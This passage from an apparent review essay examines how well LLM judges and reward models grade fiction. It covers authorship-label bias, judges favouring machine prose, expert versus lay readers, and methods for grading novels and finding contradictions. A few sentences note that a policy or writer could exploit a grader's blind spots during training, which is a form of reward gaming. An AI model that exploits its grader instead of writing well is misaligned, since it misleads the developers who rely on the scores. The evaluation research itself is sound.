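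The experts also disagreed with each other far more than the published agreement suggests. On whether an expression fitted its context, their agreement was 0.72 on a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 50%, which means they gave identical answers 86% of the time. But they marked only about 8% of expressions as not fitting. Two people who each marked 8% at random would agree $0.92^2 + 0.08^2$, or 85%, of the time, mostly because both left an expression unmarked. The experts rarely objected to the same expression. Between them they objected to 722 different expressions, but 8% of the 8,618 ratings is only about 690 objections, so allowing for rounding, each of those expressions drew roughly one objection.

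The models had to match the pooled marks of three experts who seldom marked the same things, so nobody could expect a score near 100. The experts' marks for novelty overlapped just as little, so disagreement alone can't explain why the models did worse on one task than the other. The results lack a human F1. Scoring each expert's marks against those of the other two, and the models against the same pairs, would show how far the models fall below people.

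Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether rare wording is a good sign of creativity, by comparing each expression with trillions of words of training text. They defined a creative expression as one that is novel and sensible both alone and in context. About 91% of ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions were below that standard, but experts called only about 7% of all expressions novel. Rare wording therefore raises the odds that an expression is creative, but not by enough to be a reliable sign.

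In text by the OLMo models, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to fit their context, but rarity made no difference in the human-written fiction. A grader that rewards unusual wording would therefore do more harm when scoring machine-written drafts, the kind it scores during training.

Some reward models do better than this. Saakyan and colleagues used scalar models that one of them, Tuhin Chakrabarty, had helped train on machine-written passages and experts' edits of them. Passages these models scored higher had more creative expressions and fewer expressions that didn't fit. Part of this pattern could come from the models separating *New Yorker* fiction from machine prose, because the human passages had more creative expressions.

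### Contradictions in the plot

A reader can notice an expression that doesn't fit its passage by reading the few sentences around it, but a plot hole may involve two scenes that are thousands of words apart. If a woman sells her car in the first scene and drives it to the hospital in the last, both scenes can be well written, and only a reader who remembers the sale will notice the contradiction. An experimenter can create a contradiction like this by changing one sentence in a consistent story.

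The experimenter should then test separately whether the grader can find the contradiction when asked to look for one, and whether it scores the story lower when the prompt doesn't mention contradictions. A grader could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Moëll found a similar gap with vocabulary, which R1 discussed at length but gave little weight in its scores. The second test matters more for training because the policy learns only from the score.

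A good grader wouldn't give every inconsistent story a 1, however, because some readers forgive a plot hole in a story they love.

### The same text under a different name

The cleanest experiments give graders the same text and change only the label describing its author, so any difference in score must come from the label.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 versions in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. Some judged the versions without author labels, some with correct labels, and some with the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

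| Who chose | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people by 13.7 percentage points and the models by 34.3. Haverals and Martin also give the difference as Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

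Calling one text human and the other artificial had a combined effect size of 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Compared with the unlabelled condition, GPT-4's versions lost 19.6 points with the models when the labels were correct and gained 14.7 when they were swapped.

The original labels named Queneau, and anyone who believes he wrote a passage has some reason to expect it to match the style he chose for it. But the models' judgments shifted by a similar amount when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so his fame doesn't explain their bias. Haverals and Martin tried these plainer labels only on the models, so Queneau's name may account for some of the people's 13.7-point shift. If it does, the gap between people and models is even larger than it looks.

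In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions and judged one another's. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points on average, whichever model had written the text. The models also gave opposite verdicts on the same features depending on the stated author. Written reasoning offers little protection against this bias, since a model can describe the same sentence in flattering or unflattering terms.

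The task was to match a style, so the figures don't directly measure how much a label changes a judgment of quality. An experiment on human readers by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University comes closer. According to Politis' Greek-language column *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, 1,682 Americans each read one story of about 1,000 words. Three of the six stories were by published writers and three by GPT-4, and the label was correct half the time. Readers gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, whoever had written them. The column gives no effect size, and six stories are a small sample of fiction. Weisberg, quoted in Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026), said that the highest ratings went to machine-written stories that readers believed were by people.

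Benchmarks such as LitBench don't show the grader who wrote each story, so a label effect can't explain their results. It could affect an evaluation if the prompt mentions "an AI-generated story" or a story still includes a model's remark such as "Here is your story". Developers can avoid both problems by removing every sign of authorship from the prompt and the story before grading.

### One anecdote, many genres

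Queneau's book would also make a good test of genre and tone, although Haverals and Martin did not use it that way. Every version tells the same events, so a better plot can't explain why a grader scores one version above another for quality. Haverals and Martin's selection includes a noble version, an abusive one, one in Cockney and one told as a dream. It also includes "Retrograde", which tells the events in reverse and would test the effect of scene order without making the sentences less fluent.

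If a grader gave the noble version 9 and the plain account 5, the gap would show how much it rewards an elevated register. Readers would have to score the versions too, because some of the jokes are better than others and a reader may reasonably enjoy the Cockney more than the plain account. Graders may have seen Queneau's text in training, but the 420 versions by the 14 models largely avoid this problem. Comparing these versions within each style would also test whether a grader can tell, for example, a good noble version from a poor one.

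### Would people fall for the same things?

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved in Heilig's work, accepts that the nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment. But he told AFP he wasn't sure people are very different, because almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases.

His view has some support. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which people found metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. These readers were supplying some of the meaning themselves, as a model may do when it gives nonsense a high score. Hegemon's *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations*, an essay on machine prose, revives a complaint that the critic B. R. Myers made in 2001 about prestigious American novels. Myers thought their bold wording impressed people only when they read quickly. This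 is a critic's opinion, but an experiment could test it.

Literary prizes provide weaker evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* (2026) discusses winning stories that a detection program classified as machine-written. One writer's agency says the work is his own, and detectors make mistakes. Even if the program is right, the judges rewarded coherent stories, not strings of senseless words.

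The Villanova study points to the opposite conclusion. Its researchers suggest that readers liked the machine-written stories because they were more direct and easier to follow than the human ones. Such readers seem unlikely to give high marks to text about an eschaton pooling in a void. This is only a guess, because they probably didn't read anything like it in the study.

A fair human control would give people Heilig's texts with the same instructions and scale. Each person should rate only one version of a given text, because a model that rates each text in a new conversation can't compare the versions either. Seeing the plain text next to the nonsense would also reveal what the experiment was testing.

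The control also needs ornate sentences that make sense, to separate a liking for rich language from a tolerance of nonsense. Shevlin's comparison fails for this effect if people prefer the ornate sentence to the plain one but mark it down once its nouns are shuffled, while GPT scores both ornate sentences equally. He is right if people and GPT both give the shuffled sentence high marks. Having some people skim and others read slowly would also test Myers's prediction, and including professional editors would show whether training helps.

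Raters should also say in their own words what happens in the text. A person or model that invents a plot for the nonsense has misread it. One that says nothing happens but still gives the text 9 out of 10 has noticed the lack of sense and barely penalized it. These two failures need different remedies, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Even if people turned out to be just as easy to fool on average, replacing them with a single model would still carry a risk, because a writer or program that finds the model's weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Readers have somewhat different weaknesses, so a passage that fools one may bore another, but collecting more ratings from the same model mostly repeats the same weakness. Shevlin warns that automated processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language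 models to review submissions.

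## Human-written against machine-written stories, and whose taste the graders share

A grader can favour human or machine authors even without seeing their names, because machine prose has habits that may match another model's preferences or simply be familiar to it. Haverals and Martin (2025) reported in the first version of *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* that authorship labels sway models more than people, so testing for a bias towards the prose itself requires unlabelled stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, compared readers with an LLM judge on 200 unlabelled stories.

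### Full marks for the machines

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a 2018 collection from the Reddit forum that LitBench also draws on. For another 100 prompts from the collection, they had five models write 20 stories each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, with about 2.2 readers per story. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that is older than the five that wrote stories. It gave each score in a new conversation, so its score for fluency couldn't influence its score for originality.

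The gaps below are the average for machine stories minus the average for human ones.

| Dimension | Readers' gap | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories | Judge's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 4.20 | 4.90 | 0.70 |
| Flexibility (variety of perspectives) | 0.19 | 4.34 | 4.98 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 4.43 | 5.00 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 4.42 | 4.97 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness (fit to the prompt) | 0.09 | 3.53 | 4.07 | 0.54 |
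| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 4.61 | 5.00 | 0.39 |
| Value | 0.18 | 4.65 | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 4.68 | 5.00 | 0.32 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 0.37 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.13 |
| Creativity overall | 0.11 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven dimensions, and on six of them it gave every machine story a 5. The readers' scores differed significantly between the two sets only for authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues conclude that readers found the two sets largely indistinguishable and that the judge was strongly biased.

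The table supports a milder conclusion about the readers, whose averages also favoured the machine stories on ten of the eleven dimensions, all except surprise. These ten results aren't independent, since a reader who enjoys a story tends to rate it higher on everything, but they still suggest some preference. For overall creativity, readers rated the machine stories 0.11 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The 441 sets of ratings are too few to show whether readers slightly prefer the human stories or prefer the machine stories by up to 0.36.

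The readers' gap is about the same as the judge's on creativity and more than twice as large on elaboration, because the judge's scores reached the top of the scale. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 for creativity, so the machine stories could score at most 0.10 higher, and they did. Its preference is clearer on novelty and fluency, where it scored the human stories further below the maximum. Its gaps there were 0.70 and 0.57, against 0.15 and 0.19 for readers, and these differences are too large to be due to chance.

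The judge's instructions may have caused some of the crowding at the top of its scale. The judge was to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, which a merely competent story can provide, whereas the readers' scale ran from poor to excellent. The judge also rated how well each story answered its writing prompt without seeing that prompt, so its usefulness scores mean very little.

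Tutone and colleagues compared the judge with readers on the human stories alone, which rules out any effect of a preference for machine authors. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Creativity scores were whole marks averaging 4.90, so at most ten of the 100 stories scored below 5, and the creativity correlation depends on those few. On the machine stories, no correlation can be calculated for the six dimensions where every score was the same.

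How bad these figures are depends on how well readers agree, which the study doesn't report, but HANNA's raters offer a rough guide. If the study's readers were as inconsistent about surprise as HANNA's raters, averaging 2.2 ratings would give a reliability of about 0.22. A judge that predicted the typical reader's opinion perfectly would then reach a linear correlation of only $\sqrt{0.22}$, or 0.47, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.3. For complexity, the HANNA criterion closest to elaboration, the limit would be about 0.5. The judge's 0.31 for elaboration is therefore respectable, but its 0.01 for surprise is still a failure.

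The judge also scored creativity differently from the readers. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores, while the readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge gave lower novelty and originality scores to text with higher perplexity (text that is harder to predict). Readers also tended to score such text slightly lower, but mainly for effectiveness and elaboration.

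With only one judge, we can't tell whether this is true of LLM judges in general or only of Llama 3.3 under this prompt. A newer judge might use more of the scale. The human and machine stories were also written from different prompts, and only the models were told to stay between 200 and 500 words. Most of the readers (91%) were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read those translations was comparing machine prose with human plots in machine prose, which could have narrowed the gap readers found between the two sets.

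### Experts against everyone else

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared two groups of human readers with LLM judges. The stories came from 60 people and 60 models. Each story could be up to five sentences long and had to include three given words. When the words were "stamp", "letter" and "send", the story couldn't be about posting a letter. Discarding stories that were too short or too long left 431.

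The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, who rated every story. Ninety-six British residents recruited online rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. The LLM judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The averages below are out of 5.

| Who rated | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, machine stories | Surprise, human stories | Surprise, machine stories |
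|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 1.68 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 2.01 | 3.74 |

The LLM judges had the same preference as the lay readers, but a stronger one, with a gap of 1.85 points for creativity compared with the lay readers' 1.20.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also ran automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity, and the human stories scored higher on all of them. These results agree with the experts' judgments, but the measures are crude. The surprise measure compares how far apart in meaning the words are in one sentence with how far apart they are in the next, so it can't detect a plot twist such as a letter turning out to come from a dead man. The novelty measure also didn't predict which stories the experts rated as creative.

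The best predictor of the experts' creativity scores was how much a story differed from the others written for the same three words. Its standardised coefficient was 0.56 for experts, −0.32 for lay readers and −0.58 for LLM judges. For lay readers and LLM judges, the best positive predictor was the number of different words in the story, at 0.37 and 0.42. In a five-sentence story, that number depends largely on length.

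Ismayilzada and colleagues infer that lay readers and models mistake complicated language for creativity. Their regression can't show this because it doesn't control for whether a human or a machine wrote each story. The machine stories were longer and more alike, so any group that preferred them, for whatever reason, would appear to like length and dislike variety. Running the same regression on the human stories alone would remove the problem.

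Another difference between the two groups is that the experts rated all 431 stories, while a lay reader rated about 14. The machine stories kept returning to magical transformations and mysterious transactions, and the phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in them. A reader may find the first such story inventive but is unlikely to think the same of the thirtieth. Some of the apparent effect of expertise could therefore be fatigue, and lay readers might have come to agree with the experts if they had read all the stories.

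Although the ratings were blind, the experts correctly identified who had written each story 94% of the time when asked, so they may have marked down stories they recognised as machine-written. But lay readers were right 81% of the time and still rated the machine-written stories higher. When they explained how they could tell, they called the machine stories wordy and hard to read, and the human ones more enjoyable. Perhaps they took "creative" to mean showy. If so, their creativity ratings are a poor guide to what they would choose to read.

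### Its own prose or any machine's

Tutone and colleagues describe their judge's behaviour as self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. But the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so its preference was for machine prose in general. A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, but that would not remove a preference that all the available judges share.

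Separating the two requires human stories, human readers, and several models that both write and judge. Here is an invented example with two models, A and B.

| | Stories by A | Stories by B | Stories by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Judge B | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Readers | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Each judge scores its own stories 0.4 points above its rival's. This is self-preference, because if A were simply the better writer, both judges would score A's stories higher. Both judges also show a general preference for machine-written stories, scoring their rival's stories 0.7 points above people's, while readers score the machines' stories 0.1 points below people's. A study with only judge A and A's stories would find a single gap of 1.1 points between A's stories and people's, and couldn't separate the two preferences.

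The choice of writers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study nearly separates the two, though that wasn't its purpose. No judge's company supplied more than four of the 60 models. Even if a judge added four points, the full width of the scale, to every story from its own company, its average for machine stories would rise by less than 0.3. At least 1.5 of the 1.85 points must therefore come from something else. Better quality could explain some of that, but the experts didn't find the machine stories better.

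Some of WritingPreferenceBench's judges also wrote texts for it, but the published accuracies don't show whose texts they picked. Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge one another's work, which is the right setup for testing this, but they asked about style, not quality.

Familiarity is the most likely reason a judge would favor the prose of a model it has no connection with. Models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so one model's sentences are probably easy for another to predict. The link between Llama's scores and perplexity fits this explanation, and according to Tutone and colleagues, a similar pattern appears among the human stories alone. This is still only a correlation, and predictable stories may also be tidier. Readers weakly preferred them too.

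### When the experts changed sides

Expert readers can come to prefer machine writing if it stops sounding like a chatbot. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words, working from 20 sample excerpts and a summary of what had to happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

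The same 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay readers judged the results without knowing who had written what. The writers never judged their own work. Three writers and five lay readers compared each pair, and the majority decided.

| Better writing, by majority | Experts choosing the machine | Lay readers choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, 150 pairs | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, 90 pairs | 62.2% | 68.9% |

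According to the paper's abstract, lay readers consistently preferred machine writing. For the prompted models, though, 56% of 150 pairs is within the range of chance, and the results section reports no clear preference. The experts' 62.2% is based on 90 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 72%. The two rows also differ in their authors and models, since only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only on living writers. None of this could explain the experts' 45-point shift.

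In one pair imitating Marilynne Robinson, the narrator longs for berries and for a missing woman called Sylvie. In the human version, the narrator really wants "a fresh berry, plucked from a bush in the orchard". The fine-tuned model wrote that a craving and its indulgence are the same thing. An expert preferred the machine version for the rhythm of its repeated clauses, and a lay reader found its image of the berry beautiful.

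The two groups usually gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's voice and what a character's behaviour revealed. Neither group was judging plot, because the summary fixed the events in advance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that passages this short may not show character development or structure.

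The experts' reversal suggests that they had been objecting to chatbots' default style, with its clichés and ornament, more than to anything inherent in machine text. Giving an LLM judge both sets of excerpts would test whether it favours that style. If it does, its preference for machine text should be weaker for the excerpts produced after fine-tuning, whereas people's was stronger. If its preference persists, the judge is responding to something that fine-tuning doesn't change.

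### Which lay readers, and which machines

Lay readers do not always prefer machine-written stories. HANNA's online workers, who were also lay readers, rated the human stories well above GPT-2's. Models have improved since then, and the human stories they are compared with vary from study to study.

Sears and Weisberg's study of authorship labels, published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, has the largest recent sample of lay readers. Its 1,682 participants rated ChatGPT's stories as better and more absorbing than stories written by people, according to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026). *Bot or not*, evidently an earlier version of the paper, reports the same preference among 1,498 participants.

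MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes two follow-up experiments in which 905 adults each read a human story and a machine story on the same theme and tried to tell which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If the two groups were of similar size, 40% is too low to be the result of guessing, and those readers shared an idea of machine fiction that didn't fit the stories they read. Experience with AI systems helped people tell the stories apart, but experience with fiction didn't.

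Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why such studies conflict. They combined five datasets, including HANNA and the Torrance-based test with expert readers, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict that reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the text, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. This produced two groups. Mostly lay readers made up the first, which gave more weight to sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability, while the second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm and changes of sentiment.

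Across the four datasets whose figures are discussed, readers preferred the machine text in between 2.2% and 57.6% of comparisons. The highest figure comes from business students who compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers. The lowest comes from experts who compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*. Non-experts might also have chosen the *New Yorker* stories, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure expertise. The grouping has a similar weakness, because a feature can affect a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that reader was given.

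The stronger evidence that expertise matters comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon, whose two groups judged the same pairs. But the lay readers agreed with one another only slightly, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts. If both choices were about equally common, these values mean that two lay readers picked the same passage 54% to 61% of the time, and two experts 71% to 84%.

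### Biased, or aligned with a different public?

Marco and colleagues start from a simple model of taste in which each reader adds up a story's features with personal weights:

$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\, x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the story and $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about it. Suppose story A scores 0.9 for ease of reading and 0.3 for variety of theme, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A 0.72 and B 0.52. A reader with the weights swapped gives A 0.48 and B 0.68, so the two prefer different stories even though neither has misread anything.

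A grader also gives some qualities of a story more weight than others, and on this view it is biased only relative to the readers it is supposed to represent. A grader that rewards flow suits a company selling light fiction to people who want a story that flows, but would be useless to a literary magazine. This is a good reason not to treat experts as correct and lay readers as confused.

Experts' judgments have some claim to extra weight, because experts agree with each other more than other readers do and can point to the lines that persuaded them. But people who trained in similar programmes would agree more even if the programmes had taught them a fashion. Consistency is also weak evidence of being right, since the most consistent raters in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study were the LLM judges. And experts don't always apply their own standards. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers,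 after learning that a passage they had preferred was machine-written, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability".

So a grader could, in principle, side with lay readers against experts and be perfectly well aligned. The trouble is that the evidence for such an alliance is mostly a shared preference for one kind of author, and a grader can have that without sharing anyone's taste in stories. Imagine a grader that recognises machine prose, scores it higher, and otherwise gives marks at random. If half the stories are machine-written, its correlation with a group of readers will be

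$$r = \frac{g_1 g_2}{\sqrt{(g_1^2 + 4s_1^2)(g_2^2 + 4s_2^2)}}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gaps that the grader and the readers put between machine and human stories, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of their scores within each kind. With the figures for creativity from Ismayilzada and colleagues, the gaps are 1.85 for the LLM judges and 1.20 for lay readers, and the standard deviations are about 0.67 and 0.78. The correlation comes to 0.50. With the experts, whose gap was 1.25 in the other direction, it comes to −0.55.

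This imaginary grader would appear to agree fairly well with lay readers and disagree strongly with experts, even though it couldn't tell a good machine story from a bad one. Showing that a judge shares lay taste therefore requires calculating correlations separately for human stories and machine stories. Tutone and colleagues report correlations within the human stories for a mostly lay group of readers, and these range from modest to nonexistent. Correlations within the machine stories couldn't be calculated on six dimensions, including creativity, because the judge gave all the machine stories the same score on each.

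In both studies, the judges favoured machine stories more than lay readers did wherever the scale left room for a larger preference. This also counts against the idea that the judges share lay readers' taste, since a grader that did would have no obvious reason to overshoot in the same direction each time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because raw gaps depend partly on how generously a rater uses the scale.

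Lay readers' approval of single stories is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a large number of them. In the study by Sears and Weisberg, each person read one story, so the results don't show whether someone who enjoyed it would want to read fifty more like it. The sameness that Ismayilzada and colleagues measured is a property of the whole collection, and a grader that scores one story at a time can't detect it. Such a grader could match lay readers' first impressions exactly and still give high scores to a collection that the same readers would soon stop reading.

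The defence is weakest on surprise. Llama's ratings of how well each story astonished its reader had no relation to how surprised the readers were. For the defence to hold, those ratings would have to predict the surprise of some other group of readers, and nobody has found such a group.

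## Book-length fiction and critical reviews

The stories in LitBench average 550 words, about two pages of a novel. That is too short to show a middle that drags or a comic tone that turns solemn after chapter ten. Few researchers have tested graders on book-length fiction, because paying people to read and rate hundreds of novels costs too much. Yang and Jin (2025) avoided this expense in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* by using existing reader ratings. They collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, along with 340,000 reviews and each book's average rating on Goodreads, the largest book-review site. The novels average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000.

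Yang and Jin tested only models whose training data ended in 2023, so none of them could have memorised the books or their reviews.

### Three ways to grade a novel

Most of these models could process no more than 128,000 tokens at once, which is too few for many novels. Yang and Jin compared three ways of handling books that exceed this limit.

In aggregation, the model scores one chapter at a time. It gets the chapter, a summary of the plot so far and details such as the book's genre. The book's score is the average of the chapter scores.

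In incremental updating, the model reviews and scores the opening chapter, then revises the review and score with each new chapter, using a summary of the earlier ones.

In summary-based grading, the model reads the chapters in order, updating a plot summary of up to 1,000 words and a short profile of each major character. A grader then scores the book from the summary, the profiles and a few excerpts that show the writing style.

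Suppose two sisters in a novel quarrel over their late mother's house for twelve chapters. Each quarrel is sharp and funny, so a grader that averages chapter scores might give the book 4 out of 5, even if most readers were bored by the sixth. A summary might reduce all twelve quarrels to a single clause. Incremental updating should catch the repetition, but Yang and Jin found that models tended to stick to their early assessments. Models that had praised the opening chapters barely lowered their assessments when later ones had problems, and models that began with criticism were just as slow to raise theirs.

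### How well the scores matched readers' ratings

Yang and Jin compared the models' overall scores for 150 of the novels with the Goodreads averages. The table gives Kendall's tau for two of the models.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Aggregation | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Incremental updating | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Summary-based | 0.134 | 0.144 |

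If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.15 means the model and the readers put about 58% of pairs of novels in the same order. With 150 books, the margin of error is about 0.11, so the results for reading a whole book at once can't be distinguished from zero. The margin is also too wide to show that aggregation works better than summaries. Updating was the weakest of the three methods for all six general-purpose models. This is fairly good evidence against it, though all six results come from the same books.

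One likely reason for such low correlations is that published novels differ less in quality than HANNA's stories did, which lowers any grader's correlation. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at reading a whole book at once. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlations, because these novels average more than 500 reviews each, while a HANNA story had three ratings.

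Grading from summaries costs the least because a grader can reuse them. Yang and Jin averaged five evaluations of each book because the scores varied from run to run. With GPT-4o, this cost $94 for the test set using summaries, $416 using aggregation and $499 using updating.

The best result came from NovelCritique, an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 novels. Using summaries, it reached 0.277, which means it ordered about 64% of pairs correctly. The improvement is probably real, but it may not come from better judgement of the story. The model also gets each book's title, genres and premise, so it could have learned which kinds of book Goodreads users rate highly. Testing it with those details alone would show how much the summary adds.

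### What a summary leaves out

Here is a summary of an invented novel: "After their mother's funeral, two sisters quarrel over her house, discover that she had already sold it, and make peace." It fits both of these versions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 20 pages | 190 pages |
| Quarrel | 160 pages | 105 pages |
| Discovery and peace | 120 pages | 5 pages |
| Tone | dry comedy that darkens when the sisters learn of the sale | dry comedy, with a solemn sermon halfway through that nothing prepares for |

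Version B spends most of its length on the funeral, rushes the ending, and changes tone for no reason. A grader given only the summary has to give both versions the same score. Excerpts help it judge the prose, but a few paragraphs can't show whether the tone stays consistent over 300 pages, and they probably won't include the sermon.

A better summary would record how many words each event takes and label the mood of each chapter. This would give the grader some evidence about pacing and tone with little extra work.

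Yang and Jin's results offer only weak evidence of this loss. When GPT-4o used summaries instead of chapters, the correlation between its writing scores and readers' overall ratings fell from 0.102 to 0.045, while the correlation for plot rose slightly, from 0.143 to 0.153. This fits the expected pattern, but the changes are within the margin of error, and the correlation for writing rose for two of the six models.

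Readers gave the fantasy romance *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5. GPT-4o described its storytelling as well-paced, while NovelCritique called the pacing somewhat slow and the story too long and repetitive. NovelCritique's review reads more like a disappointed reader's, but the model had only a summary and some excerpts, which can't show how slow the book feels over 300 pages. It may have learned that readers often make this complaint about similar books. A grader can therefore comment plausibly on pacing without having measured it.

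### Contradictions between chapters

Consistency is easier to test than pacing, because a checker can quote the two passages that conflict. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, which has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and defines 19 kinds of error. Most concern facts, time or characters' memories, but some concern unexplained shifts in tone and style. The LLM o4-mini extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and reports each contradiction with quotations.

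A geographical fact and the passage that contradicted it were an average of 31% of the story's length apart, compared with 5% for confusions of narrative perspective.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of the errors, and 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found 171.

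This doesn't show that the checker reads better than a careful person. Each writer finished all 200 stories in two days, at a dollar per story. If the stories were as long as the ones the benchmark asks for, reading them at a normal speed would take more than 100 hours, so the writers must have skimmed. The test also used errors planted by a language model, which may be easier for another model to spot than errors that arise naturally.

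The automatic judge did less well in a small check on ordinary stories. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers looked for errors in 36 stories written for the benchmark's prompts and confirmed five. The judge found four of them but also raised four false alarms, so half of its reports were wrong. Eight reports are too few for a precise estimate, but false alarms should make up a larger share of reports when real errors are rare.

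Some contradictions are deliberate. An unreliable narrator may describe the same night in two incompatible ways, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish such a contradiction from a mistake.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to 100,000 words, the length of a novel. They found that its usual measure, errors per 10,000 words, became misleading at that length. When a judge read whole stories, the reported rate fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. If both falls were about 40%, a story five times as long produced only 1.8 times as many reported errors. Wan and Chen say this happens because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions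 that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. With this limit, the judge found explicit planted contradictions as reliably in long stories as in short ones.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also scored the quality of the writing from 1 to 10. One of the systems it graded wrote each chapter from a running summary of the earlier ones. The judge counted 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in this system's 10,000-word stories and 11.8 in its 100,000-word ones, but gave them nearly the same quality scores, 8.95 and 8.96. Richer plots in the longer stories might have made up for the extra errors. The figures would also fit a judge that finds contradictions when asked but gives them little weight when scoring quality.

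No human readers checked these scores, and the error counts depend heavily on the judge. With o4-mini as the judge, Li and colleagues' study counted about 0.1 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the count was 5.4 in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. Both studies used prompts from the same benchmark and counted each kind of error at most once per story. Missed errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since o4-mini found more than half of the planted errors. The two judges probably differ in what they count as a contradiction.

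### Readers as a yardstick

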